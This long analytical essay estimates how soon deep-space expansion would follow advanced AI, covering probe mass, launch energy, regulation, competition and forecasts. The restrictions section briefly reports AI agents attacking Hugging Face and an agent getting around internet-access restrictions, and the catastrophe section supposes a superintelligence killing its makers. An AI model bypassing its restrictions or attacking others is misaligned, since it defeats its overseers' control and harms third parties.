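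A partial swarm that captured 0.1% of the Sun's output would collect 3.8 × 10²³ watts, about 19 billion times the power humanity uses now, or some 6 billion times after conversion losses. It would need only ten more doublings to be complete, which is why some writers worry about whoever starts first.

### What an interstellar probe would weigh

The first probe could leave long before a swarm was finished, if somebody knew how to build one. Armstrong and Sandberg separate the replicator, the part that lands and copies itself, from the rocket that slows it down. They put the replicator's mass at 30 grams, including its AI and arms. Memory is no obstacle at that size, since a gram of DNA can hold about 10²¹ bits. Their main evidence that a replicator can be so small is that acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram, can grow into trees that make more acorns.

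But an acorn is as weak a guide as the fruit fly, because a replicator on an asteroid would start from bare rock in a vacuum. Metzger's first lunar delivery cannot copy itself, yet it weighs about 250,000 times as much as Armstrong and Sandberg's replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg take as their upper limit a 1980 design by Robert Freitas for a 500-tonne replicator that needs 500 years to reproduce, largely because it gathers fuel slowly.

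The replicator's mass matters so much because the probe has to carry the fuel for braking. At these speeds the rocket equation becomes:

launch mass ÷ final mass = e^(artanh(*v*/*c*) ÷ (*u*/*c*))

Here *v* is the probe's speed, *u* is the rocket's exhaust speed and *c* is the speed of light. Artanh(*v*/*c*) is nearly equal to *v*/*c* at low speeds but grows without limit as *v* approaches *c*. A fission rocket might have an exhaust speed of 4% of light speed. To stop from half the speed of light, it would have to weigh about a million times as much as its payload, so a 30-gram replicator would need a probe of about 31 tonnes. To stop from 99% of light speed, the probe would have to weigh more than Jupiter.

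Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each type of rocket to a speed it can handle, rounding the masses up. The last column below shows how long a complete swarm would have to collect sunlight to power probes to every galaxy in range.

| Braking method | Speed | Probe mass | Galaxies in range | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
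| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

The probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works only for trips to the most distant galaxies. The count of 4.1 billion galaxies is lower than MacAskill and Moorhouse's 10 billion, perhaps because it includes only bright ones.

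The fission design is closest to existing technology, but its mass depends heavily on exhaust speed. If the exhaust moved half as fast, the probe would weigh about 30 million tonnes instead of 31 tonnes. Antimatter would make the probe much lighter, but each probe would need kilograms of it, and physicists have never made even a millionth of a gram. A magnetic sail, which would brake against thin gas and magnetic fields at the destination, could replace most of the fuel, but Armstrong and Sandberg leave it out to be cautious.

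### Launching probes and getting them through the dust

A rocket that also had to reach cruising speed on its own fuel would be far heavier still, so a launcher that stays behind would accelerate the probe. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest using coilguns, which push a projectile along a line of electromagnets, or laser or particle beams. They assume that half of the launcher's energy reaches the probe.

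They do not say how long the launcher would be. A coilgun that accelerated a probe at 10,000 times Earth's gravity, roughly what the electronics in guided artillery shells survive, would need a barrel 140 million kilometres long to reach half the speed of light, nearly the distance from Earth to the Sun. For 99% of light speed, the barrel would stretch past Neptune. Sturdier probes could use shorter barrels. A laser would need no barrel, but its beam would have to stay on the probe over similar distances. Laboratory guns have reached several kilometres a second, while half the speed of light is about 150,000 kilometres a second.

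The energy for one probe is easier to supply. A 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light has 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. Allowing for losses in the launcher, sending it would take about as much energy as the world now uses in a year and a half. Industry using 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs could supply that in nine days.

The "six hours" in the title of Armstrong and Sandberg's paper is the time needed to collect enough solar energy to launch the fusion probes, two for each of 762 million galaxies. The probes' kinetic energy equals one hour of the Sun's output, but the swarm captures a third of the sunlight it intercepts and the launcher loses half of that, so the launch takes six hours of sunlight. A swarm that intercepted 1% of the Sun's output would need about 25 days with the same losses.

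Six hours is only the time needed to collect the energy, and a real campaign would take much longer. Launching all those probes in six hours would require 70,000 launches a second. If each replicator weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, collecting the energy would take about 750 to 11,400 years, depending on the method.

Dust could stop the probes even if everything else worked. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe could survive a blow of that size and repair itself, but nothing larger. The number of probes to launch for one to arrive, on average, is:

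*R* = e^(*dAρ*)

where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's frontal area and *ρ* the number of dangerous grains in a given volume. For the farthest galaxies and a frontal area of one square centimetre, *R* is about 31, so they send 40 to each galaxy. But *ρ* is in the exponent. If intergalactic space had ten times as many dangerous grains, about 700 trillion probes would have to leave for every one that arrived.

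The small frontal area is another weak point. Five kilograms might fit behind one square centimetre, but 35 tonnes of solid uranium with the same cross-section would be about 18 kilometres long. A wider probe would need a shield, which the calculation leaves out. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable parts of their design.

Space inside the Milky Way is much dustier than the space between galaxies, so Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching straight from the Sun to other galaxies may be impossible. They suggest building a few staging posts several thousand parsecs outside our galaxy. A parsec is 3.26 light-years, so reaching the first post would take at least 10,000 years. In that case, the first launches would go to nearby stars or to these posts, and the mass launch to the rest of the universe would come much later.

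### Departure and arrival

On the fastest assumptions, the first probe could leave within a few years of a working off-Earth factory, since the energy and materials for it would not be hard to find by then. At half the speed of light, a probe would take a little over eight years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and five million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, which is 2.5 million light-years away. Probes to the edge of the reachable universe would travel for tens of billions of years. During that time, the expansion of space would carry more and more galaxies out of range of anyone who left later.

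On arrival, a replicator would have to find an asteroid or a planet, collect sunlight and make its first tools. It would then repeat the sequence of building factories and a Dyson swarm and launching more probes. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, each probe flies directly to its target, because stopping at every star along the way would waste time. A replicator that reached a new galaxy would send probes to all the galaxy's stars almost at once, so two or three generations would be enough to reach nearly every star. Even the 500 years that Freitas allowed for reproduction would be short compared with the journey.

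This part of the plan depends on machines that work after millions or billions of years in the cold. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if a probe's contents can stay inert on a long trip between stars, they could probably stay inert on a longer one between galaxies. The oldest working spacecraft have lasted about half a century. Engineers could test a replicator on an asteroid near home and fly it to a neighbouring star, but they could not test the longest voyages in advance. Even at 99% of the speed of light, news that a probe had reached Andromeda would arrive about five million years after the launch.

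## What could hold the two apart or reverse their order

The timetables for lunar factories, Dyson swarms and probes assume somebody builds about as fast as the technology allows. But companies may be slow to adopt AI, governments may restrict it, and whoever controls it may see no reason to leave Earth. A war could also end the project.

### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, makes the best-known case for a long delay. They point out that a new AI ability has little economic effect until companies turn it into products, reorganise their work around it and satisfy regulators. In a presentation with the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

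The usual precedent is electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in 1882, but American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s. At first, owners swapped the steam engine for one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. In an interview published by O'Reilly, Narayanan predicted that rebuilding business software around AI would also take decades, for reasons that have little to do with how fast AI improves.

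Some writers who expect AI to advance quickly expect the economy to lag. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an online essay, lists court cases, legal compliance and old computer systems among the obstacles, and criticizes people for dismissing them by appealing to competition. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* predicts an intelligence explosion and faster science, but its growth forecasts are orders of magnitude below those of economists who expect explosive growth. If the physical economy took 40 years to absorb advanced AI, space expansion would miss the 10-year and 30-year windows even if every later step went quickly.

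Binder replies that advanced AI would spread more like skilled workers than like a machine, because it could fit into a company as it is. He also calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error", because nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for predicting the date of an industrial explosion, but each year of slow adoption after advanced AI arrives could add a year to the gap between advanced AI and deep-space expansion.

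A better reply is that space expansion doesn't need the whole economy to adopt AI. The history of electricity is about the average factory, whereas one company or space agency could build the 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment in Metzger's lunar plan. SpaceX already owns AI models, satellites and rockets, and the Moon has no old factories to rearrange. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a similar exception for criminals and hostile states, who can use a new AI ability without waiting for large organisations to adopt it. Slow adoption would therefore delay the industrial explosion on Earth more than the first off-Earth factory. It would still affect a lunar factory while that factory needed chips from Earth.

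### Restrictions on AI and robots

The effect of a restriction on the gap depends on when it applies. Slowing AI research before advanced AI arrives would delay both AI and space expansion, and could bring them closer together. If annual launch mass grew by 25% a year during a ten-year delay, launch capacity would be about nine times as large when advanced AI arrived as it would have been without the delay. Limiting robots, factories and power stations after advanced AI arrives would lengthen the gap.

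AI companies did hold back in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, it announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Binder mentions that the United States also briefly put export controls on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5, days after its release.

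These events show that developers and governments will slow down when something frightens them, but a 30-year window is almost 800 times as long as a two-week pause. The pauses also concerned AI training, not robots or factories.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for slower AI development across the industry. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes his proposal for an agreement with China that would include a speed limit on using AI to develop AI. Amodei also wants to hold China back with export controls on chips and tighter security at American laboratories. His plan therefore depends partly on keeping rivals behind, which is harder to sustain for 30 years than for three.

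Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone could keep other countries from getting dangerous AI for long. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Those limits could be enforced only because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. AI depends instead on widely known methods, and Kapoor and Narayanan think rival states can match the leading models within months.

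Governments could control advanced chips somewhat as they control uranium, because only a few factories make the chips. But if the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability kept falling tenfold a year, an AI that needed 1,000 chips would need one after three years. A limit on chips would therefore soon fail unless research on algorithms stopped as well.

Physical industry is easier to watch than software. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that countries could agree to build only so many chips or power stations a year, or require people to supervise robots. Energy use would take about six years to grow 60-fold if it doubled every year, but about 84 years if an agreement held growth to 5% a year. The agreement would also have to cover factories on the Moon, or it would give companies a reason to move there.

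### Reasons to stay near home

Even without restrictions, the owners of an automated economy might have little reason to leave Earth for some time. At the growth rates Binder considers, waste heat would not become a serious problem for 6 to 15 years, and until then most production would probably be cheaper on Earth. But anyone who planned ahead would start early, because a lunar factory would take more than a decade to grow large even if it doubled every year. Room to grow on Earth could therefore explain a delay of a decade or two, but a delay of a century would require much slower growth or another cause.

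A preference for staying close together could cause a longer delay. Ivliev (2026) surveys several versions of this idea in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, including John Smart's transcension hypothesis, which predicts that advanced civilisations will turn inward, toward ever denser and more efficient computing, instead of spreading out.

The speed of light gives this some physical basis. A signal crosses a one-metre computer in about three billionths of a second but takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. For minds that thought much faster than ours, a distant colony would be almost useless as part of a shared computer. *Against the Empire* (2008) similarly proposes that advanced civilisations will resemble compact city-states, and calls the belief that they will inevitably colonise the galaxy "an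 unsupported dogma".

Fast communication is a good reason to keep computers close together, but they still need energy. A civilisation could put its computers in one place and still collect sunlight from all around its star, so transcension would rule out a galactic empire but not a Dyson swarm.

Ivliev also discusses the aestivation hypothesis, according to which civilisations might lie dormant until the universe is colder. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit is proportional to temperature, so the same energy would allow more computing later. This is a reason to postpone using resources, but a civilisation planning to wait billions of years would probably want to secure them first.

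Ivliev describes a different argument about motives, made by the astronomer Sergey Popov. Popov expects civilisations to leave more of their largest decisions to AI. If people want to settle the galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, Popov argues, a rational AI might see no point in it. Ivliev replies that a rational AI would still want insurance against disaster, scientific knowledge and safe copies of what it valued.

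Ivliev adds that a small probe would be cheap. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which would cost about $1 million as electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The launcher, the design work and the energy lost during launch would cost far more, at least at first. Still, a probe would take so little of a civilisation's wealth that a weak motive may be enough to send one. Ivliev expects this to lead to slow, inconspicuous expansion. Sending such probes would count as an interstellar launch if they could build something lasting when they arrived.

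Nobody has found signs of a civilisation that has spread through our galaxy, and some writers take this as evidence that advanced civilisations stay home or fail. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that rapid growth may be unsustainable on a galactic scale, so that civilisations either never spread widely or collapse after doing so. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) objects that whatever prevents expansion would have to affect every species and every colony, forever, because colonies around different stars would make their own decisions. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) adds that natural selection would favour civilisations that did expand, as it seems to have done on Earth.

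These replies are strong when lack of interest is meant to explain an empty galaxy, since a single ambitious civilisation would undermine that explanation. They are much weaker against the claim that lack of interest could easily add decades to the gap between advanced AI and space expansion. For a 30-year gap, only the people and AI systems on one planet would have to hold back, and only for those 30 years. Because they would not yet have spread to other stars, a single government or treaty might still bind them all.

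*Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) argues that many civilisations that have settled a galaxy would go on to settle others, because they have the means and no known reason to stop. That may be true, but we can't infer from it whether a civilisation that has never left home will start expanding. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) stresses that such a civilisation would expand by choice, not necessity.

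### War and catastrophe

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that AI may destroy civilisations before they can settle other planets. He notes predictions that AI could surpass human intelligence within a few decades, but thinks a self-sustaining human presence on several planets may take "many decades, possibly centuries". In the meantime, everyone would live on one planet. Military AI could turn a crisis into a nuclear war, or a superintelligence could kill its makers with an engineered virus.

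Garrett estimates that technical civilisations typically last 100 to 200 years and checks this against the failure to detect any. His version of the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending out radio signals, simplifies to:

*N* = 0.01 × *L*

Here *N* is the number of civilisations and *L* is how many years each lasts. If *L* is between 100 and 200, the Milky Way would contain only one or two civilisations at a time, so finding none would not be surprising.

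However, the factor of 0.01 assumes a 10% chance that a suitable planet develops life, intelligence and technology, and Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower. If the chance were one in 10,000, there would be only one civilisation at a time even if each lasted 100,000 years. We therefore can't infer from the silence whether civilisations are short-lived.

Garrett also allows for little help from AI in his timetable for space, although he expects AI to be a key tool for settling other planets. He thinks a machine civilisation would be especially well adapted to space, so an AI that destroyed humanity wouldn't necessarily stop expansion. Only a catastrophe that also destroyed the machines, or left them unable to maintain themselves, would end both AI and space expansion. A nuclear war could do this if it came before robots could run mines and chip factories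 without people. A smaller war might delay space expansion by wrecking launch sites and factories, or speed it up, as the German army's interest in missiles sped up the development of rockets.

### Whether competition would defeat restraint

Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion but would be very unlikely to stop it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology. Other countries would always be tempted to adopt it, and Binder expects that at least one would.

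The more countries that could build an automated economy, the less likely it generally is that all of them would refrain. Suppose 20 countries could build one, and each had a 95% chance of refraining for 30 years. If they decided independently, the chance that all of them refrained would be about 36%. With only two such countries, it would be about 90%. Real countries' decisions would not be independent, however. A powerful alliance could hold the others back, or one country's defection could lead many others to follow.

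Two rivals may be enough to break an agreement if neither can see what the other is doing. Each would fear that the other was secretly building and would want to start first. How much a cheat could gain depends on how long the rival takes to notice and respond:

lead = 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

If industry doubles every year, the two-year head start in Binder's example gives the cheat four times its rival's production. If the rival responded within three months, the cheat would be only about 19% ahead, and would stay that far ahead if both then grew at the same rate. If industry doubled every month, the same three months would give the cheat eight times the rival's production.

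Countries could therefore verify an agreement in the early years, when growth would be slowest, because new power stations and factories are hard to hide from satellites. Forethought argues that this makes restraint easier, because countries would face the same choice repeatedly and could punish each other for cheating. For example, the United States could promise to limit its new power stations, and China could do the same for as long as the United States kept its promise. Leaders on both sides would also have a selfish reason to agree, since they could lose power if the economy doubled every six months.

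Binder's argument is much weaker if one country or alliance is far ahead of the rest. The leader could go slowly without being overtaken, and might be able to stop others from going faster. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and why having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year lead in technology. But a country would probably have to let its industry grow quickly to get that far ahead. It would then be free to expand into space or stay home, so the length of the gap between advanced AI and deep-space expansion would depend on what its leaders wanted.

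Competition over industry on Earth doesn't immediately become competition over space. Rivals could spend a decade filling deserts with solar panels before either gained much from the Moon. After that, the competitive pressure could return more strongly, because nearly all of the Sun's energy misses Earth, and a factory in the asteroid belt would be harder to inspect than one on Earth. Binder's argument is convincing against one country holding back alone, and against many countries holding back for decades without a written agreement. It is much less convincing against a verified agreement among a few powers for ten or twenty years, which would be enough to move space expansion outside a 10-year window.

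### Space before AI

Large settlements or off-Earth industry could come first only if advanced AI arrived much later than many researchers expect. Governments might halt AI research for decades, or AI might stop improving once it can run robots but before it can replace scientists. In either case, launch would also have to become far cheaper, and somebody would have to keep paying for settlement.

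Suppose 100,000 people lived on the Moon with supplies from Earth. If each needed ten tonnes of equipment, about a sixth of the International Space Station's mass per crew member, they would need a million tonnes in total, and delivering it would require launching about four million tonnes into Earth orbit. If the mass launched into orbit each year grew by 25% annually from its 2025 level and a tenth of it went to the settlement, this would take until around 2060. Even at $200 per kilogram, launch alone would cost $800 billion, or $8 million per settler.

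Such a settlement would still depend on Earth. Metzger's plan is a better guide to when self-sustaining industry could exist without advanced AI, because its robots need to learn only about as well as a mouse. Suppose work began with NASA's planned lunar base in 2032 and engineers needed 20 years to develop the equipment. The industry might become self-sustaining about 12 years after that if the printers met their targets. With the printers available when Metzger and colleagues wrote, the six generations of equipment could take 60 years.

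The table compares these rough dates with the two AI dates that Binder mentions.

| Milestone reached without advanced AI | Possible date | Delay needed if AI was due in 2030 | Delay needed if AI was due in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people on the Moon, supplied from Earth | 2060 | 30 years | 10 years |
| Self-sustaining industry, fast printers | 2065 | 35 years | 15 years |
| Self-sustaining industry, slow printers | 2110 | 80 years | 60 years |

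If advanced AI was already several decades away, deep-space expansion could come first without an extraordinary delay to AI. If AI would otherwise arrive around 2030, a halt to its development would have to last at least three decades for space to come first. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, so agreements can last that long, but an AI agreement couldn't rely on controlling an ingredient as hard to make as enriched uranium. A halt could also slow space expansion, since AI companies that want data centres in orbit are among the most promising customers for cheap launch.

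A technical plateau would avoid the need for a treaty, but only if robots became good enough to mine, smelt and repair one another while AI remained unable to do most research. This is possible, since a robot that welds well doesn't have to understand rocket design. But Binder notes that the methods behind progress in language and vision are also improving robots, so a plateau in either AI or robotics might well hold back the other. Rockets would also have to keep improving for decades. By the end of the example with 100,000 settlers, annual launch mass would be almost 2,500 times the 2025 record.

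If a halt on AI lasted long enough for deep-space expansion to come first, that expansion would make the halt harder to enforce. A settlement that could make its own chips could resume AI research days or months away from the nearest inspector.

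## Estimating the gap and its uncertainty

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of the gap between advanced AI and deep-space expansion that looks more than five years past AI's arrival. Separate forecasts of each date are easier to find, but subtracting one from the other would give an answer that depends heavily on what each forecaster means by AI and by settling space.

### When advanced AI might arrive

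Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would give up its human programmers to keep. A higher milestone is AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Advanced AI falls between the two because it must do the work of every kind of scientist and engineer but needn't match the best of them.

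The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An August update added a simple calculation based on how much AI speeds up programming at AI companies. Kokotajlo thinks programmers there work twice as fast with AI as without it, a gain of 1. He estimates that the gain doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up, or a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If programmers now work only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range in one METR trial, the same calculation gives 33 months.

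Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan Halstead is more cautious and gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as the technology allows, which the AI Futures Project does not want them to do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The plan depends on a verified deal between the United States and China, and the project puts the chance of something like it at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

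In late October 2026, the median forecast on the website Metaculus was that the first general AI would arrive in November 2030, with a 50% chance that it would arrive between March 2028 and October 2036. To qualify, a system has to pass a long conversation test, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car with a robot. The median forecast for a weaker kind of general AI, which doesn't have to pass the robot test, was September 2027.

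Many experts have given later dates, but forecasters have underestimated AI before. Participants in a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU, which test mathematics and general knowledge.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in late 2023. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116. The two questions mean almost the same thing, so the 69-year difference suggests that the researchers had no firm date in mind.

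### When people expect to settle space

Most public forecasts of space settlement are about people on Mars. According to *When will the first tourist land on Mars?* (Kostas, 2022), Metaculus forecasters expected the first landing in January 2044 (as of October 2025) and the first tourist after 2050. Metaculus' *What will be the population living on Mars in 2050?* (2022) has a median forecast of about three people and a 0.4% chance of more than a million.

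Forecasts of larger settlements are less stable. The Metaculus forecast for *Will humans have a sustainable off-world presence by 2100?* (Pshyeah, 2018) fell from 60% in October 2024 to 40% in November 2025. For a large rotating colony of the kind O'Neill proposed, Metaculus' *When will the first O'Neill cylinder variant be completed?* (2021) has shown a median of 2097, while another copy of the question shows 2079. Only 35 people had answered in each case, so a few people changing their forecasts could account for the difference.

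Individual opinions vary even more. *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars* (2019) reports that Musk expected colonies on Mars as early as the 2050s, while the astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell thought self-sustaining towns would take 50 to 100 years. An academic at the Australian National University, writing in The Conversation, thinks a self-sustaining Martian colony is centuries away. In Do the Math's *Space Case* (2025), the physicist Tom Murphy guesses that people have demonstrated perhaps 0.1% of what they would need to live off Earth, and possibly only 0.001%. He would find settlement more believable if a colony supported itself for decades on Mount Everest or ten metres under the sea.

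Murphy's test is a good one for human settlement, but it is less relevant to an uncrewed factory, which needs no food, air or medicine. There seem to be no forecasts of when uncrewed industry of this kind will arrive or when an interstellar settlement mission will launch.

A few small forecasts cover Dyson swarms. *In what year will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere?*, a play-money market on the website Manifold, is about a structure that captures at least 1% of the Sun's output. Its traders give a 25% chance that one will be built by the end of 2099 and a 59% chance of "never". Traders on another market, *Will there be a Dyson Sphere around the Sun before 2110?*, give a 22% chance. That is lower even though the deadline is ten years later, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

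The only public forecast that ties a Dyson swarm to the arrival of AI is a Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024), where AGI means artificial general intelligence. The 46 forecasters gave a 0.3% chance. On a related question, forecasters gave a 0.8% chance that, five years after AGI, another spacecraft will have overtaken Voyager 1 as the farthest from Earth. Overtaking Voyager 1 is a fair test for fast interstellar probes, because one travelling at half the speed of light would pass it about two days after launch. Forecasters therefore think near-light-speed spacecraft are very unlikely within a few years of AI.

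Metaculus forecasters expect much more to happen on Earth. The median forecast in *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024) is 422,000 terawatt-hours a year, about 2.4 times present use and close to what Binder's model gives five years after full automation. But Metaculus forecasters also expect the economy to be growing by only 7.4% a year at that point, a rate that would double it in about ten years. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, though Epoch AI points out that measured growth could fall under full automation. According to Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), the questions are normally conditional on AI not having caused human extinction, so the forecasts leave out futures in which AI kills everyone and then expands into space.

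### Why the two dates cannot simply be subtracted

Combining separate forecasts can produce impossible results, even when all of them are about AI. Metaculus forecasters expect weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months after that, in January 2030. Yet their median date for general AI, a much lower bar than superintelligence, is November 2030. Different people answered these questions, and we cannot safely add the median from one to the median from another.

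Most space forecasts also do not state what they assume about AI. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, presumes that the people who could negotiate rules for space think very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years is extremely unlikely. Someone with that view who gives a date is forecasting for a world in which AI changes little. Suppose that a Martian colony is 300 years of ordinary progress away and that AI cannot shorten six of those years. If AI did the rest ten times as fast, the colony would take about 35 years. A forecast that puts expansion centuries away is therefore compatible with a gap of a few decades.

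The two dates also depend on each other. For example, AI research might turn out to be easy or hard, with equal odds. In the easy world, advanced AI arrives in 2030 and a large space industry follows ten years later. In the hard world, AI arrives in 2060 and the industry takes another 60 years. The average dates are 2045 for AI and 2080 for space, but the 35-year gap between them occurs in neither world. If AI arrived in 2030, a forecaster still using the average space date would expect a gap of 50 years, when the actual gap would be ten.

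The gap between advanced AI and deep-space expansion is probably longer if AI proves hard to develop. If AI needs far more practical experience than developers expect before it can do research, robots would probably need more practice too. A shortage of chips or electricity would slow both AI research and the factories that came after it.

But if AI arrives late because governments held it back, the gap might be shorter, since rockets, robots and computing would have had more time to improve. Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement to slow AI collapsed, developers could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they signed it, and progress would be that much faster. His plan would pause AI at the level of top experts in the mid-2030s and let the economy grow by up to one doubling a year. Five years at that rate would make the economy 32 times as large before superintelligence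 arrived. We can therefore infer little about the gap from AI being late unless we know why it is late.

### Adding up the steps

A better method is to add up the time each step would take after advanced AI arrives. The table does this for a nearly complete Dyson swarm. Its research times come from the earlier example of a 60-year project, six years of which AI cannot shorten. AI does the rest 100 times as fast as people in the fast case, ten times as fast in the middle case and no faster in the slow case. After the research, an off-Earth industry of 10⁹ kilograms (a million tonnes) doubles 46.5 times to reach 10²³ kilograms.

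| Case | Research | Doubling time | Growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6.5 years | 1 month | 3.9 years | 10.4 years |
| Middle | 11.4 years | 1 year | 46.5 years | 57.9 years |
| Slow | 60 years | 5 years | 232.5 years | 292.5 years |

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, so the slow case is not absurdly pessimistic about growth. Stone's estimate of 20 to 60 years to build a swarm implies growth between the fast and middle cases, or slightly slower than the middle case.

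These totals leave out the growth from a 100-tonne seed factory to the first million tonnes, which takes another 13.3 doublings. Including this growth lengthens the wait for the swarm and lets us compare milestones. All times below are in years after advanced AI.

| Case | Seed factory works | A million tonnes of industry | Swarm capturing 1% of sunlight | Nearly complete swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
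| Fast | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Middle | 11 | 25 | 56 | 71 |
| Slow | 60 | 126 | 284 | 359 |

If the seed factory can make all its own parts, it is a self-sustaining industry from the day it starts working. In the middle case that happens 11 years after advanced AI, and the nearly complete swarm comes 60 years later. Even for people who accept every number in the middle row, whether AI and space expansion arrive within 30 years of each other depends on whether "expansion" means lunar factories or a Dyson swarm. An interstellar launch doesn't fit in any column because it depends mainly on research.

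The swarm's completion date depends more on doubling time than on research time. Growing from the seed to a nearly complete swarm takes about 60 doublings, so each month added to the doubling time delays the swarm by five years, but delays the first million tonnes by only 13 months. Halving the research time in the middle case would save less than six years on either milestone.

The fast case is probably too fast, because it assumes the same research time for factories that double every month as for factories that double every year. Monthly doubling needs much more advanced technology. If that technology were 500 years of ordinary research away and AI could not shorten 20 of those years, the research would take about 25 years even if AI made the other 480 years' work go 100 times as fast.

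The cases also assume that fast research goes with fast growth. If the three research times were equally likely, and so were the three doubling times, the fast case would have a one-in-three chance if research and growth were perfectly linked and a one-in-nine chance if they were independent. The link is probably strong but imperfect. AI that is good at research would also design better factories, but slow permits or a shortage of chips could still limit growth.

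### If expansion never follows

The totals apply only to futures in which development continues. The chance of reaching a milestone by a given year is the chance that it is ever reached multiplied by the chance that it is reached by that year, if it is reached at all.

As a rough judgement, if expansion happens, the fast case has a 20% chance, the middle case 50% and the slow case 30%. There is perhaps a 20% chance that off-Earth industry never reaches a million tonnes, and a 40% chance that nobody ever builds a nearly complete swarm. The second figure is higher because a swarm requires every step that the smaller industry does, and governments would have decades longer to stop it.

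| Milestone | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million tonnes of industry, if certain to happen | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| The same, with a 20% chance of never | 16% | 56% | 56% |
| Nearly complete swarm, if certain to happen | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| The same, with a 40% chance of never | 0% | 12% | 42% |

Using only three cases makes the probabilities jump instead of rising smoothly, so the exact figures shouldn't be taken seriously. They do show how misleading a single typical date can be. If the swarm is certain to be built, its median date is 71 years after advanced AI. With a 40% chance that it is never built, the median moves to 359 years, even though construction is no slower in any of the three cases. If that chance were above 50%, as it is on Manifold, there would be no median date.

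If 80 years passed after advanced AI without a nearly complete swarm, that would rule out the fast and middle cases and raise the chance of the "never" case from 40% to 69%.

### The record of space forecasts

People have repeatedly set dates for space settlement that proved far too early. In August 1969, weeks after the first Moon landing, von Braun proposed sending two ships and twelve astronauts to Mars in November 1981. A task group offered President Nixon schedules with a Mars landing as early as the 1980s, but he chose the space shuttle instead. In 1974 O'Neill gave 1988 as the earliest date for a colony of 10,000 people and 2008 for one that could hold millions. Musk planned to have people on Mars by 2020 and to cut the price of the trip to $200,000, according to Futurism's *When Will the First Human Space Colony Be Established?*.

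Von Braun expected a Mars landing about 13 years after his proposal. If the Metaculus forecast of 2044 is right, the landing will have taken 75 years, nearly six times as long. O'Neill allowed 14 years for his first colony, but 52 years after his proposal, nobody has started building one.

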